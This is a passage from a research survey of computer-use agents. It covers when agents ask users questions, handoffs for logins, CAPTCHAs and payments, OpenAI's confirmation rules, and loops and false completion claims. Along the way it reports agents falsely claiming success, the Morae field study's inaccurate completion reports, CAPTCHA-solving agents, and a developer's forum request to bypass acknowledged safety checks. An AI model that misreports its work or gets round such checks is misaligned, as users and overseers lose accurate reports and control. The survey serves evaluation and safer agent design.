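| Published total | 45.5% | 54.0% | 69.0% | 73.8% |

The last total doesn't match the rows above it. Weighted by the number of scenes, the final model's results come to about 70.4%, so reinforcement learning probably added one or two points rather than five. That would make the lead over the best baseline about 16 points instead of 20, which is still large.

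Most of that lead comes from scenes where the right action depends on something only the user knows. An agent that never asks can get these right only by luck, so the low baseline scores are weak evidence of how well those models operate software. The baselines did well on sensitive actions, probably because the user's written answer usually approved what they would have done without asking.

The results also don't show how often the agent asks needlessly. It got about 30% of normal scenes wrong, but the published figures don't separate needless questions from misplaced clicks. The 32-billion-parameter model identified the type of scene correctly only about 75% of the time before reinforcement learning, so the agent seems likely to ask some needless questions.

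### Learning to ask on a phone

Ai and colleagues trained InquireMobile, a phone agent that uses its `call_user` action in a similar range of situations. They sorted these situations into five categories: confirming the user's intent, privacy and security, risky actions such as payments and deletions, combinations of these, and other cases.

To find realistic cases, the team collected 80,345 screenshots from people exploring apps on real phones. Annotators kept the 975 that called for the user's involvement and wrote a task that could have led to each one. Of the 975 screens, 571 were about the user's intent, and only 52 were classed as risky. The team added 3,000 examples of ordinary phone use so that the model would keep its ability to operate a phone.

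The model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, first learned to imitate these examples and then went through reinforcement learning with GRPO. The reward includes up to 1 for the type of action, up to 1 for its details, and either 1 for the right output format or −1 for the wrong one.

The part of the score for details depends on whether a click lands on the target, but for a question it is a BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences the question shares with the annotator's version. "Which address should I use?" and "Where do you want it delivered?" mean the same thing but share almost no words, so a good question worded differently from the annotator's scores lower.

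Some of the 190 test instructions are very vague, such as "One of my socks is torn" from a user who wants to buy new ones. The team also made the phones awkward to use by signing out of accounts, turning off location access and hiding apps in folders. About 200 people recruited in stations, schools and shopping malls rated the agents from 0 to 5.

| Training | Asked correctly | Completed the task | Satisfaction |
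|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.10 |
| Imitation only | 27.9% | 2.2% | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 5.3% | 5.8% | 1.45 |
| Both | 52.6% | 7.9% | 2.25 |

Reinforcement learning alone hardly taught the model to ask questions, probably because the untrained model almost never asked any, so there were few to reward. Once the model had learned by imitation to ask often, reinforcement learning could improve the timing of its questions.

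The fully trained agent completed 15 of the 190 tasks (7.9%), only three more than a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older general model. An agent that asks the right question still has to find the app, read the page and click accurately, and this one often failed to do so.

Every test instruction was designed to need the user at some point, so the asking score doesn't measure whether the agent would avoid needless questions on an ordinary task. The ratings offer some evidence, as participants complained that the agent trained only by imitation made repeated, redundant requests that didn't help complete the task.

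### Keeping a list of what is still unknown

At each screen, VeriOS and InquireMobile decide whether to ask the user a question. *ReInAgent* (Jia, He and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a list of the details a task requires, called slots, for the whole run. For an order of milk tea, the slots might include the shop, the size and the maximum price. One model fills in what it can from the instruction and asks the user for the rest before the first click. It adds slots when a screen requires a new choice, such as the sugar level.

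A second model operates the phone and can use a `HELP` action when the screen contradicts a slot, for example when the user wants a taro milk tea for under 14 yuan but the shop charges more. The first model then asks the user, replaces the old price limit with the new one and updates the remaining steps. Without that update, the agent might later reject the tea because of a limit the user has already raised.

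With notes on how each app works, ReInAgent completed 82% of its shopping, food delivery, flight and hotel tasks in 90 runs, and caught 32 of 41 conflicts between the request and the screen. Without the notes, it completed 70%. Mobile-Agent-v2, an earlier phone agent, completed 57% with the same notes. The tasks were chosen to contain missing or conflicting details, so an agent that couldn't ask the user was bound to do badly on many of them. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the missing details matter than that slots are the best way to collect them.

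### Pausing when the choice belongs to the user

When an agent chooses one of four equally cheap drinks, a sighted user who is watching can see the other three, but a blind user may never learn that there was a choice. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Morae* by having four blind or low-vision people use a web agent for a week on their own tasks.

The participants gave the agent 576 feasible tasks, and it reported completing 484, but only 189 of those reports were accurate. In 113 cases the agent had made a plain mistake, and in 182 it had settled something the user should have decided. Of those 182, 107 involved details the user hadn't given, such as a travel date, and 75 involved several options that fitted the request equally well. Failing to ask therefore led to more false reports of completion than execution mistakes did, but execution problems affected more tasks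 overall when the 92 unfinished tasks are included. When the researchers reviewed some of the runs with the participants, they found that in 95% of the cases with ambiguous choices, the participants hadn't realised that other options existed.

The web agent Peng and colleagues built in response, Morae, decides when to pause in three stages.

1. It separates out critical actions, which either involve the user's preferences or reveal information needed to judge whether there is a choice. If the user wants the cheapest drink, sorting the results by price is a critical action, and it comes before any question.
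2. It writes questions to itself, such as whether more than one item fits the request, and answers each with "yes", "no", "unanswerable" or "not important". Any "yes" means that the task is ambiguous. It also checks whether it has collected enough detail for the user to make an informed choice.
3. If the task is ambiguous and the details are sufficient, it pauses and asks. If the details are insufficient, it collects more first. If nothing is ambiguous, it continues.

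When Morae pauses, it builds a small form that works with a screen reader. The form has buttons or text boxes for each open choice and lists any default values, so the user doesn't have to describe every preference in one message.

Peng and colleagues tested Morae's pausing on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which needed a pause. Tasks averaged 5.4 steps, and the pause belonged at step 3.8 on average. They compared Morae with simpler versions of itself and with Operator, OpenAI's web agent at the time.

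| Method | Paused at the right step, when a pause was needed | Finished the task, when no pause was needed | Share of pauses that were right | Share of needed pauses made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to pause if unsure | 18.0% | 33.1% | 60.0% | 18.6% |
| Questions to itself at the start only | 32.3% | 25.0% | 30.2% | 40.8% |
| New questions at every step | 41.1% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 57.9% |
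| Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 59.7% | 69.8% |

Giving priority to critical actions nearly doubled the share of Morae's pauses that were correct, compared with having it ask itself new questions at every step. The simpler versions often paused before finding out what the options were. About four in ten of Morae's pauses were still wrong, and it finished fewer of the tasks that needed no pause than Operator did. Its overall lead of 55.2% to 53.1% comes entirely from tasks that needed a pause, where stopping at the right step counted as success whether or not the agent could have finished the task afterwards.

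Ten other blind or low-vision people then used Morae, Operator and the agent from the field study on tasks in an online shop, a calendar and a document editor. Each person did nine tasks.

| | Morae | Operator | Field-study agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tasks completed | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Average time per task | 129 s | 87 s | 56 s |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
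| Usefulness, out of 7 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 3.2 |

Morae took about 43 seconds longer per task than Operator, mainly because participants were making choices. But if these times are averages over all nine tasks, each completed task took about 210 seconds with Morae and 200 with Operator. The questions added little time per completed task because they prevented failures.

Some of the preference for Morae probably comes from a difference other than pausing. Morae played sounds to mark its progress, whereas Operator streamed pictures of a remote browser, which a screen reader can't read.

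All ten participants preferred Morae, but they wanted different amounts of involvement. One was happy to let the agent proceed independently and suggested a setting for how often it pauses. Another wanted the agent to report how confident it was in the options it offered.

### What clearer instructions do for repeated runs

An ambiguous instruction can also make an agent unreliable, since the agent may interpret it differently from one run to the next. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran three agents on OSWorld tasks, three times per task, and counted how often all three runs succeeded. They then tried three changes.

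In one of the three setups, a language model rewrote each instruction to include whatever the scoring script would check, such as an exact file name, without turning it into a list of steps. People corrected rewrites that had made a task impossible or trivially easy. In the other two, the agent kept the original instruction but could try again up to five times after a failure. In one of these, it was told only that it had failed. In the other, a simulated user, played by a language model with inside knowledge of the task, described what was wrong in two to four sentences.

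Each cell gives the average success rate, followed by the share of tasks solved in all three runs.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 57.6%, 45.4% | 70.2%, 61.2% | 50.8%, 35.7% |
| Clarified instruction | 68.1%, 57.6% | 73.1%, 67.3% | 55.5%, 38.2% |
| Retries, told only of failure | 64.5%, 55.7% | 73.2%, 66.8% | 62.3%, 49.6% |
| Retries with the user's feedback | 73.0%, 63.2% | 77.4%, 70.6% | 72.7%, 63.4% |

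GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well in one run with a clear instruction as in several attempts with an unclear one. Kimi 2.5 gained more from retries, and much more still when the retries came with feedback.

Clarification mainly helped GPT-5 solve more tasks, and most of its inconsistency remained. The gap between its average success rate and the share of tasks it solved in all three runs shrank only from 12.2 to 10.5 points. Even with clear instructions, it failed at least one of its three runs on 42% of tasks.

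These gains are larger than an agent could expect from asking questions. The agents in this experiment never asked anything, and the simulated user gave feedback after every failure. A real user may not notice a failure, and an agent that wrongly believes it has succeeded has no reason to ask. The feedback also drew on knowledge of what the script would check. Some of the "ambiguity" it removed was a mismatch between the script and a reasonable reading of the task, which a real user might not care about.

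### Does asking defeat the purpose of delegating?

People hand a task to an agent so that they can stop thinking about it, and every question brings their attention back to it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 users of such agents for *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*. They report that slow operation and constant requests for confirmation led to long waits, even on simple tasks, until users felt they might as well do the work themselves.

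But the best reply to this objection also comes from the interviews. One participant asked how anyone ordering milk tea could know all the customisation options, or their exact names, in advance. Many people want the agent to do the clicking but still want to make the choices themselves. If the agent never asks, they have to think of everything beforehand or accept whatever it picks.

The objection is strongest for short tasks. If ordering lunch by hand takes two minutes, and the agent stops after one minute to ask a question and wait for a reply, the benefit is probably gone. In an hour-long task, three questions matter much less, especially if they come together at the start. But at the start the agent hasn't yet found some of the options it will need to ask about, and it may ask questions that turn out not to matter.

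The drawbacks of asking a question also occur at different times. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) presents a mathematical model with separate penalties for interrupting someone, for the time they spend answering and for the delay to the task. An agent that finds the answer itself and withdraws its question saves the user the time of answering, but the notification has already interrupted them.

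### Measuring needless questions

Counting questions is a crude way to measure the burden on the user. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, charge 1 unit for each question, up to 1 more if it is hard to read, and up to 1 more if it wasn't worth asking. A language model rates readability (*r*) from 0 to 20 and value (*v*) from 0 to 10, so each question costs

1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10).

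A clear question about something only the user knows might score 16 for readability and 9 for value, which gives an effort score of 1.3. An unclear question about a price shown on the product page might score 8 and 2, which gives an effort score of 2.4. To check the measure, people compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they saw a difference in effort, they agreed with the measure 75% of the time.

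The team tested eight models on customer service and shopping tasks with simulated users who gave details only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Limits of one to three questions reduced the burden on users' attention by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden only from 29.5 to 24.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with an average of 13.7 under the limits.

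How often a model asked didn't predict how much it gained from asking. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much per unit of attention as any other model.

A limit doesn't help the agent choose which questions to ask, so the team added a review before each one. The model checks a memory that holds the user's replies word for word, then approves the question, replaces it with a better one or blocks it. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13%, with a small loss in task score. Computer-use agents might benefit more, since many keep only their last few screenshots and could easily ask for something the user told them 30 steps earlier. That is a guess, because these tests didn't involve operating a screen.

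Agents can also adapt to how busy the user seems. In *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing details, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a progress score of 64.9% when its prompt described the user more like a supervisor, and 56% when the prompt described a very busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. However, it gained nearly 50% more from each question it asked with the executive prompt.

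Recent agents seem to ask few questions on computer-use tasks, and often about the wrong thing. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 web tasks, both in the original wording and as four simulated users would phrase them. These users left out details or added conditions of their own. Average completion fell from 68.9% with the original wording to 44.1% with the users' wording. The agents could ask up to five questions per run but asked only 609 in total, fewer than one for every four runs. Only 24% of these questions were about something the user had left out.

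Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question did not recover the lost points. In about 60% of the cases where agents lost points, they had acted on what the user wanted and got it wrong, which a question alone wouldn't fix.

### What simulated users can't show

Most of these experiments use simulated users, which can answer thousands of questions, behave consistently with every agent and withhold a detail until the agent asks for it. The experiments can therefore measure whether an agent notices that something is missing, asks about the right thing and uses the reply. They compare agents fairly as long as the simulated user treats them all alike.

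These simulated users are more helpful than real ones. In *PersonaCUABench*, the language model that plays the user has the original instruction, so it can supply any detail the benchmark will check. In VeriOS, the answers were written in advance. Neither simulates a user who replies an hour later, misremembers a date, changes their mind or gets irritated enough to stop using the agent.

Simulated satisfaction ratings have a similar weakness, though they can expose problems with a benchmark's scoring. In one of Li, Cao and colleagues' examples, an older client wants to agree on a fixed price before the agent sends a job offer. The agent stops before sending it, so the benchmark counts the task as a failure, but the simulated client rates the agent 5 out of 5. That rating makes sense, but it doesn't show how a real client would feel about the fifth such stop in a week.

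None of these studies measures how often people answer a question without reading it. The closest evidence is from Morae's user study, where participants' choices varied much more than with the other two agents. Always accepting the first option would have produced more uniform choices, so the participants were probably reading the forms. But researchers paid them $100 an hour and watched them for two hours, and someone facing the tenth pop-up of a working day may be less attentive.

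## Handing control to the user for logins, CAPTCHAs and payments

When an agent reaches a login page, it should hand over control instead of asking for the password, because a password typed in reply would stay in the conversation record. Some other steps need only a confirmation, where the user approves the action and the agent performs it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill on the supplier's website. The site shows a login form, then a CAPTCHA (a test to tell people from programs), then a button that pays the bill with a stored card.

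| Step | What the agent lacks | Does the user's approval supply it? | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in | The password | No, because the agent would still need the password | Handoff |
| Pass the CAPTCHA | A person to take the test | No, because the agent would still be a program | Handoff |
| Pay | A decision to spend the money | Yes | Confirmation |

A password typed by the agent would appear in plain text in its log, even though the password field usually shows dots. The model types by sending the harness a command that contains the text.

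A handoff protects the user's password, but once the user has logged in, the agent can read and change most of what the user could. OpenAI warns in its help page *ChatGPT agent* that its agent can then reach emails, files and account settings. It also warns of prompt injection, where text on a web page tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions.

The user's approval matters less for a CAPTCHA because the site's owner set the test. In a handoff, a person solves the CAPTCHA and the agent immediately resumes control. This does no harm if the owner only wants to stop programs from opening thousands of accounts, but if the owner wants to keep out all automated visitors, it gets the agent past a rule that applies to it.

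A payment with a stored card requires no secret. The user can decide whether to approve it by reading the payee and the amount, and either the user or the agent can then click the button. But if the user has to enter a card number or a code the bank sends to their phone, the agent needs to hand over control as well as ask for confirmation.

### The steps of a handoff

ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator's functions, works in a browser on OpenAI's servers. Its takeover mode covers most of the steps below, though other harnesses may handle them differently.

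1. Trigger: the agent recognises the login form in a screenshot, or the harness detects it by a fixed rule. A rule is more dependable when the harness can read the page's code, which normally marks password fields. A harness that has only screenshots must rely on a model.
2. Message: the agent tells the user which site it has reached, what to do there and when to return control.
3. Release of the controls: the harness stops executing the agent's actions, including any in the queue. OpenAI's API can return several actions at once, so a leftover click could land while the user is typing. In ChatGPT agent, the user chooses "Take over browser" from a menu.
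4. Recording: the harness stops taking screenshots. ChatGPT agent captures none while the user has control.
5. Signal to resume: the user returns control explicitly. A harness could instead resume when the page changes, but a login page may change several times, for example between the password and a one-time code.
6. New screenshot: the harness captures the page before the model chooses its next action, because the model's last picture still shows the login form.

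The site's address is the most important part of the handoff message because the user is about to type a password into a page the agent chose. If the agent followed a link to a fake copy of the site, the password goes to whoever made the copy.

The pause in recording protects the user, but it leaves the agent unaware of what the user did during that time. A user who has just logged in may pay the bill while still in control. If the agent's notes list paying as the next step, the agent could pay again, so it should check that the bill is still unpaid before paying.

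The agent's first screenshot after the user returns control may show a bank balance or a one-time code left on the screen. ChatGPT agent's screenshots stay in the conversation history until the user deletes the chat, and OpenAI then removes them within 90 days.

The user can also start a handoff, for example by taking over after noticing that the agent is on the wrong page. Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) reviewed eleven agents in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* and made user control one of four main categories in their account of how to design such agents.

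### Confirming at the last moment

In its current instructions for developers, OpenAI recommends that the agent finish all the safe work and pause immediately before the risky action. To pay an electricity bill, for example, the agent would open the bill, select the card and stop at the payment button. It should then explain the action and the risk to the user. One confirmation may cover several risky actions if they are clearly defined and about to happen, but it may not cover vague later steps.

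Sensitive data is an exception to this timing. The agent has to ask before it types the data, not just before it submits the form, because OpenAI counts typing as transmission. A web page can read a field before anyone presses "Submit".

The page may change while the agent waits for the user's answer. A sample program in OpenAI's API guide checks that a click falls on the permitted control, then checks again just before clicking in case the page has changed. A payment needs a stricter check that the payee and amount match what the user approved.

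If the user declines, the harness must not execute the action and must report to the model which actions ran and which did not. Otherwise, the model may declare the task done as if the payment had gone through.

### OpenAI's rules for the three cases

*Computer-Using Agent* (OpenAI, January 2025) describes the model behind Operator. The table compares the rules for OpenAI's own agents with those the company now gives developers who build on its models.

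| | OpenAI's own agents | Rules for developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in | Operator asked the user at login details; ChatGPT agent pauses for a takeover | The agent may proceed if the user's request explicitly allows it, and otherwise asks |
| CAPTCHA | Operator asked the user | The agent asks every time |
| Purchase | Both agents ask before completing it | The agent asks every time |
| Bank transfer | OpenAI trained both agents to refuse | The agent asks before any financial transaction |

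The developer rules require a handoff only for the final step of changing a password and for getting past a safety barrier, such as a paywall or a browser's warning about an insecure connection. A June 2026 version of OpenAI's guide *Computer use* already had the same division into handoff, confirmation every time, and approval in advance.

Changing a password requires a handoff, while logging in can require only advance approval. This is probably because a mistake in a new password can lock the user out, whereas a login the user asked for does little by itself.

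OpenAI's developer rules class passwords as sensitive data, which an agent may use only if the user has supplied or authorised them, and forbid agents to guess them. A user could therefore put a password in the request and allow the agent to type it. The rules require the user's consent, but they don't keep the password from the model. ChatGPT agent's takeover mode hides it from the model, and OpenAI advises users of ChatGPT agent not to type passwords into messages.

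### How often the agents ask

Before releasing Operator, OpenAI ran it without its safeguards on 100 requests of the kind it expected from users. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which were easy to reverse. In the other five, it sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed email labels in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and ordered the wrong food.

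OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. On 607 test tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have. If mistakes are spread evenly over those cases, a 90% reduction requires users to catch nearly every mistake they are asked to confirm. That seems optimistic, especially when the confirmation message omits the detail that is wrong. For example, a user can't catch the wrong date on a medication reminder if the agent only asks whether to save it.

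OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) reported similar results for ChatGPT agent and gave separate figures for the most serious actions. The two versions of Operator ran on different models, GPT-4o and o3.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before a relevant action | 91.0% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
| Asks before changing permissions, for example on a shared document | 100.0% | not reported | not reported |
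| Asks before sending high-stakes messages | 99.9% | not reported | not reported |
| Asks before completing a financial transaction | 100.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89.0% | 92% | 98% |

OpenAI says the 91.0% is an underestimate because many of the apparent failures came from limitations of the test. If the 99.9% for high-stakes messages is a simple percentage, it implies at least about 670 trials. The figure for financial transactions is given without a number of trials, so it can't rule out rare failures.

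These figures measure recall, or how often the agent asks when it should. They don't count needless confirmations, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. They also don't measure handoffs. An agent could ask reliably before every purchase and still try to log in by itself.

ChatGPT agent refused account transfers less often than either version of Operator. If it accepted one, it would probably still ask before completing it, since a transfer is a financial transaction, and the user could stop it then.

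### Supervision and safety checks

OpenAI's agents also had a watch mode, in which the user has to stay and watch but doesn't approve each step or take over. On sensitive sites such as email services, Operator paused when the user became inactive or left the page. At launch, ChatGPT agent kept watch mode on for the rest of the run once it had entered a sensitive context, such as a signed-in bank account. A handoff for a login could therefore require the user to supervise the rest of the run, which removes much of the benefit of delegating.

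OpenAI's system can also send API developers pending safety checks, whether or not the agent decides to ask the user. Each check arrives with the model's requested actions and includes an identifier, a code for the type of problem and a message. The application has to acknowledge the check before the run can continue.

The API returns an error if the application doesn't acknowledge a safety check. A developer posted this error on OpenAI's forum, in *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, and asked how to make the agent ignore such checks and continue. One of the developer's checks had the code `malicious_instructions`. An application can acknowledge every check automatically, so an acknowledgement doesn't prove that a person read the warning. The sample program in OpenAI's current guide stops at any pending check, and the guide advises developers to add a human approval step only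 if their application can handle it.

The API has no separate handoff action, so a request for help with a login arrives as an ordinary message. A harness that ends the run whenever it receives an ordinary message would close the browser when the user needs it to log in.

### Handoffs in OS-MAP

OS-MAP uses `CALL_USER` to mark the limit of what the agent may do alone, and a script fills in the email address or password at Google logins.

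OS-MAP uses a script in place of the user, so it tests whether an agent calls for help at the right page but little else about a handoff. The script is always available, never types the wrong password and never moves to another page. OS-MAP also scores the final state of the machine, so its score doesn't distinguish a failed login from a mistake later in the task.

Chen and colleagues found that about 15% of failures came from agents using actions outside the permitted set or the wrong output format. UI-TARS-72B, one of the most successful agents in the test, could not be prompted to follow OS-MAP's action set at all, so it probably had no working way to call the user. Adding a handoff action to a prompt therefore doesn't ensure that a model trained on other actions will use it.

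### Agents that may attempt a CAPTCHA

OpenAI's rules allow an agent to attempt a CAPTCHA if the user approves it each time. Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, goes further with the open agent for phones, websites and desktops presented in its *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026). CAPTCHAs appear in the agent's published prompts among the uses of an ordinary mouse or touch action. The agent can also call `CallUser` to request a takeover or more information, but the example in its phone prompt is a choice between several suitable options, not a CAPTCHA.

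Ant Group also trained the agent on CAPTCHAs, one of its five families of training tasks. It argues that an agent can't work from start to finish if it stops at every login or registration, and that CAPTCHAs interrupt the collection of training data.

The first argument is about convenience for the user, who may have a legitimate reason to be on the site. It doesn't address the site owner's objection, because the owner can't tell this user's agent from a program that opens accounts in bulk. The second argument is weaker, because collecting training data is the kind of automated traffic that many CAPTCHAs are meant to stop. OpenAI's requirement to ask each time at least means that a person is present, but the site owner still isn't consulted.

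### Where handoffs break

A handoff can fail because the user is away. Users of ChatGPT agent can schedule tasks to repeat daily, weekly or monthly, and a login may expire between runs. The agent can then leave the run paused, or end it with a message that the user still needs to log in. Declaring the task infeasible without mentioning the login would suggest that the user can do nothing about it.

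According to the *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, the agent sometimes goes ahead if the user doesn't respond to a request for feedback. This may be reasonable for choosing the colour of a slide, but an agent asking to make a payment has to treat silence as a refusal.

Benchmarks often remove the user. In one of its OSWorld prompts, OpenAI told the model that nobody would be watching and that it shouldn't ask for confirmation, and gave it the passwords for the computer and an email account. In a web-task prompt in *CUA eval extra information*, OpenAI told the model not to ask the user anything if it ran into a problem. These instructions suit a test with no user, but high scores under them don't show that the agent would hand over a login or wait for approval.

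The login page may also time out before the user returns, perhaps two hours later, or the site may end the session after the user logs in but before the agent finishes. In either case, the agent needs to hand control to the user again.

A related failure occurs when a harness saves the conversation with the model but closes the browser during the wait. OpenAI warns developers that continuing a conversation through the API doesn't restore the browser session or the login. The conversation history then shows that the user has signed in, while the new browser shows a signed-out page. The harness should keep the browser open, or at least tell the model that the browser is new.

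An agent can also resume on the wrong page. A user may return control after entering the password, without noticing that the site now requires a one-time code. The agent should be able to see this in a fresh screenshot and hand over again. It is harder for the agent to notice that the user has logged in to the wrong account, because the page looks as expected. For example, the electricity bill on the page may be for the user's office instead of their home. If the agent names the account when it asks the user to confirm the payment, the user has a chance to catch the mistake.

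OpenAI says that after a takeover, ChatGPT agent tries to continue from where it stopped, but it may have to set up the run again or ask the user to take over a second time.

Finally, the agent may never hand control to the user. It may type a made-up password, look for another way into the account or declare the task infeasible. The harness can catch some of these cases by blocking typing into password fields, but only if it can identify those fields.

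### Making some handoffs unnecessary

The simplest way to avoid a handoff is to stay logged in. ChatGPT agent keeps its cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a returning browser, so one login may last for several runs. But the agent can then also access the account during unrelated tasks, when a malicious page could try to exploit that access. OpenAI recommends logging out of sensitive sites or clearing the browser's data afterwards.

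A password manager could take over the user's part in many logins. At the agent's request, it would compare the page's address with the stored one, enter the password and report only that it had done so. The address check would also stop it from entering the password on a fake copy of the site, which a hurried user might not notice. The script that simulates the user in OS-MAP similarly enters the credentials without a person typing them.

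Even if a password manager fills in the field, the agent may still be able to see the password. An agent that works from screenshots could click the icon that reveals it. An agent that writes code might be able to read the field directly, and OpenAI now recommends code execution over separate mouse and keyboard actions for GPT-6 Astra. The password manager would have to block the agent's access to the page until the manager had submitted the form. It would also need a way to obtain one-time codes, or the user would still have to step in.

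For CAPTCHAs, a possible alternative to handing over to the user is for agents to identify themselves. ChatGPT agent signs every request it sends to a website, using a published standard, HTTP Message Signatures. OpenAI holds the secret key that produces the signature, and the site can check the signature with a matching public key. A site that trusts the signature could let the agent in without a test, or turn it away. The browser name sent with the request is less useful, because the AI Agent Index found that it can look like an ordinary Chrome browser's.

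A signature shows which company's agent sent a request, but not that a person is watching or has approved a particular purchase. It can replace a CAPTCHA meant only to keep out unknown or abusive programs, but not one meant to ensure that the visitor is a person. OpenAI publishes instructions for site owners who want to let ChatGPT agent in, but if an owner does nothing, the site will probably keep showing the agent the same CAPTCHA as any other automated visitor.

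For payments, the user could sign a mandate in advance that states what the agent may spend, with whom and until when. For the electricity bill, it might allow one payment of up to €100 to the supplier before the end of the month. The payment provider would reject any payment that didn't fit the mandate. A similar permission in the user's request would be weaker, because the model might misinterpret it. An agent that follows OpenAI's developer rules would still have to ask, because they don't accept advance permission for payments.

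A mandate limits how much an agent can spend, but it doesn't check what the agent buys. It would have allowed Operator's mistaken food order if the restaurant and price were within its terms. Mandates therefore suit regular bills with a known payee and a predictable amount better than purchases where the agent has to choose between products.

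## Repeating failed actions, stopping too early, and checks against both

When no user is available to take over, an agent that meets an obstacle may repeat the failed action until its step budget runs out, or declare the task done although nothing has changed. Both errors often start with an action that didn't work, and a remedy for one can make the other more likely.

### How many steps go into loops

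Abhyankar and colleagues measured looping in GTA1, an agent in which a large model plans each action in words, such as "click the blue 'Open' button", and a smaller grounding model turns the plan into screen coordinates. They ran it on 39 OSWorld tasks with a budget of 100 steps. In the runs that failed after more than 50 steps, loops took up 66% of the steps.

The team counted consecutive steps as a loop if they matched in at least two of four ways: similar plans, similar actions, clicks within 50 pixels of each other, or nearly identical screenshots. In these loops the plan was right, but the grounding model chose the wrong coordinates. The click missed and the screen stayed the same, so the planner produced the same plan and the grounding model chose the same wrong place again.

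One task was to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome. The planner tried to scroll through the list of search engines, but the grounding model kept choosing points near the tab bar. The planner noted several times that the list had not changed, but this did not correct the coordinates. The run hit the 100-step limit after wasting 72 steps in ten loops, the worst of which cost $8.47 and took 27 minutes.

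The 66% figure covers only long failures by one agent, and loops are concentrated in long failures. The matching rule can also count legitimate repetition, such as formatting one table cell after another, as a loop. GTA1 escaped 54% of its loops and abandoned its approach in 37%. Only 9% lasted until the step limit, so after most loops the agent still has to decide how to end the run.

Loops were a much smaller problem for the stronger agent that Kumar and colleagues audited. Nearly all of its failures ended with the agent wrongly declaring the task done. Six failures reached the step limit, and the team found loops in four of them.

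### Detecting a loop

The simplest way to detect repetition is to count identical actions. *LocalLSTC* (2026) presents a control system for locally run agents, in which the harness skips a mouse or keyboard action if it would be the third identical one in a row. The harness also compares actions together with their results. After three repetitions of a command or five of an interface action, it blocks the next attempt, and the agent has to plan again.

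Counting identical actions in a row misses loops that contain more than one action. *MatToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of materials science software, describes an agent that had to open a file in a subfolder but clicked alternately on two neighbouring entries in the file dialog until the budget ran out. No two consecutive clicks were the same, but the screen at step 49 was identical to the one at step 45.

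Kumar and colleagues tried a rule for longer patterns. It flags a run if the same sequence of three actions occurs at least three times over more than 40 steps, and at most 8 of the last 20 actions are new. The rule agreed with human reviewers on 12 of 15 long runs. It wrongly flagged an agent that was formatting cells one at a time, and it missed agents that rotated through different wrong approaches without repeating a sequence. Three of the agent's four loops were similar, with the agent returning to the same spreadsheet dialog about every 15 steps and switching between menus, macros and scripts.

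An agent can also catch a failed action before it becomes a loop. In *Don't Act Blindly*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, VeriGUI, to state the effect it expects from each action and compare that with the new screenshot before choosing the next one. They included artificial failures in the training data to teach it to recover. They report fewer failure loops and more successful recoveries, while performance on standard tasks stayed competitive.

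### More steps, more false completions

If agents fail because they run out of steps, a larger budget should help. Lee and Choi (2026) tested this in *CANDID* with two open models small enough to run locally, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and OpenCUA-7B. They varied the step budget from 15 to 100 and the number of earlier screenshots in the model's input from none to four.

Loops and false completions were the main failures in nearly every setting. With more steps or a longer history, fewer runs ran out of steps, but those runs mostly ended in false completions instead of successes. Raising the budget from 50 to 100 steps changed Qwen's success rate from 35.3% to 35.4% and OpenCUA's from 27.2% to 26.1%.

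With a limit of 50 steps, Qwen reached the limit in 135 of 361 tasks on average and falsely claimed success in about 97. OpenCUA, with a limit of 100 steps, reached it in 19 tasks and falsely claimed success in about 241.

Stronger agents gain more from extra steps but show a similar shift. In *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, Han, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same 361 tasks. Without a completion check, raising the budget from 15 to 50 steps cut its failures from about 136 to 111, but its false completions rose from 73 to 98. With another 50 steps, it solved almost no more tasks and made seven more false completions.

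### Success criteria, a gate and a judge

Han and colleagues built VLAA-GUI, a system that tackles both failures at once. Its completion check works as follows.

1. At the first step, the agent writes one to three success criteria as statements about what the screen should show, for example that the slide number is red. If the user gave an exact value, such as a font size, the agent must find that value on the screen or in the output of a command.
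2. At every later step, the agent compares each criterion with the evidence so far. This is the completion gate. It allows a completion claim only if every criterion has evidence and the screen is stable.
3. When the agent claims to be done, a judge reviews the claim. The judge is a separate call to the same model. It receives the original instruction, the current screenshot and the recent steps, so it can notice a requirement that the agent left out of its criteria. It must see evidence for every requirement, including confirmation that a file was saved or a message sent.
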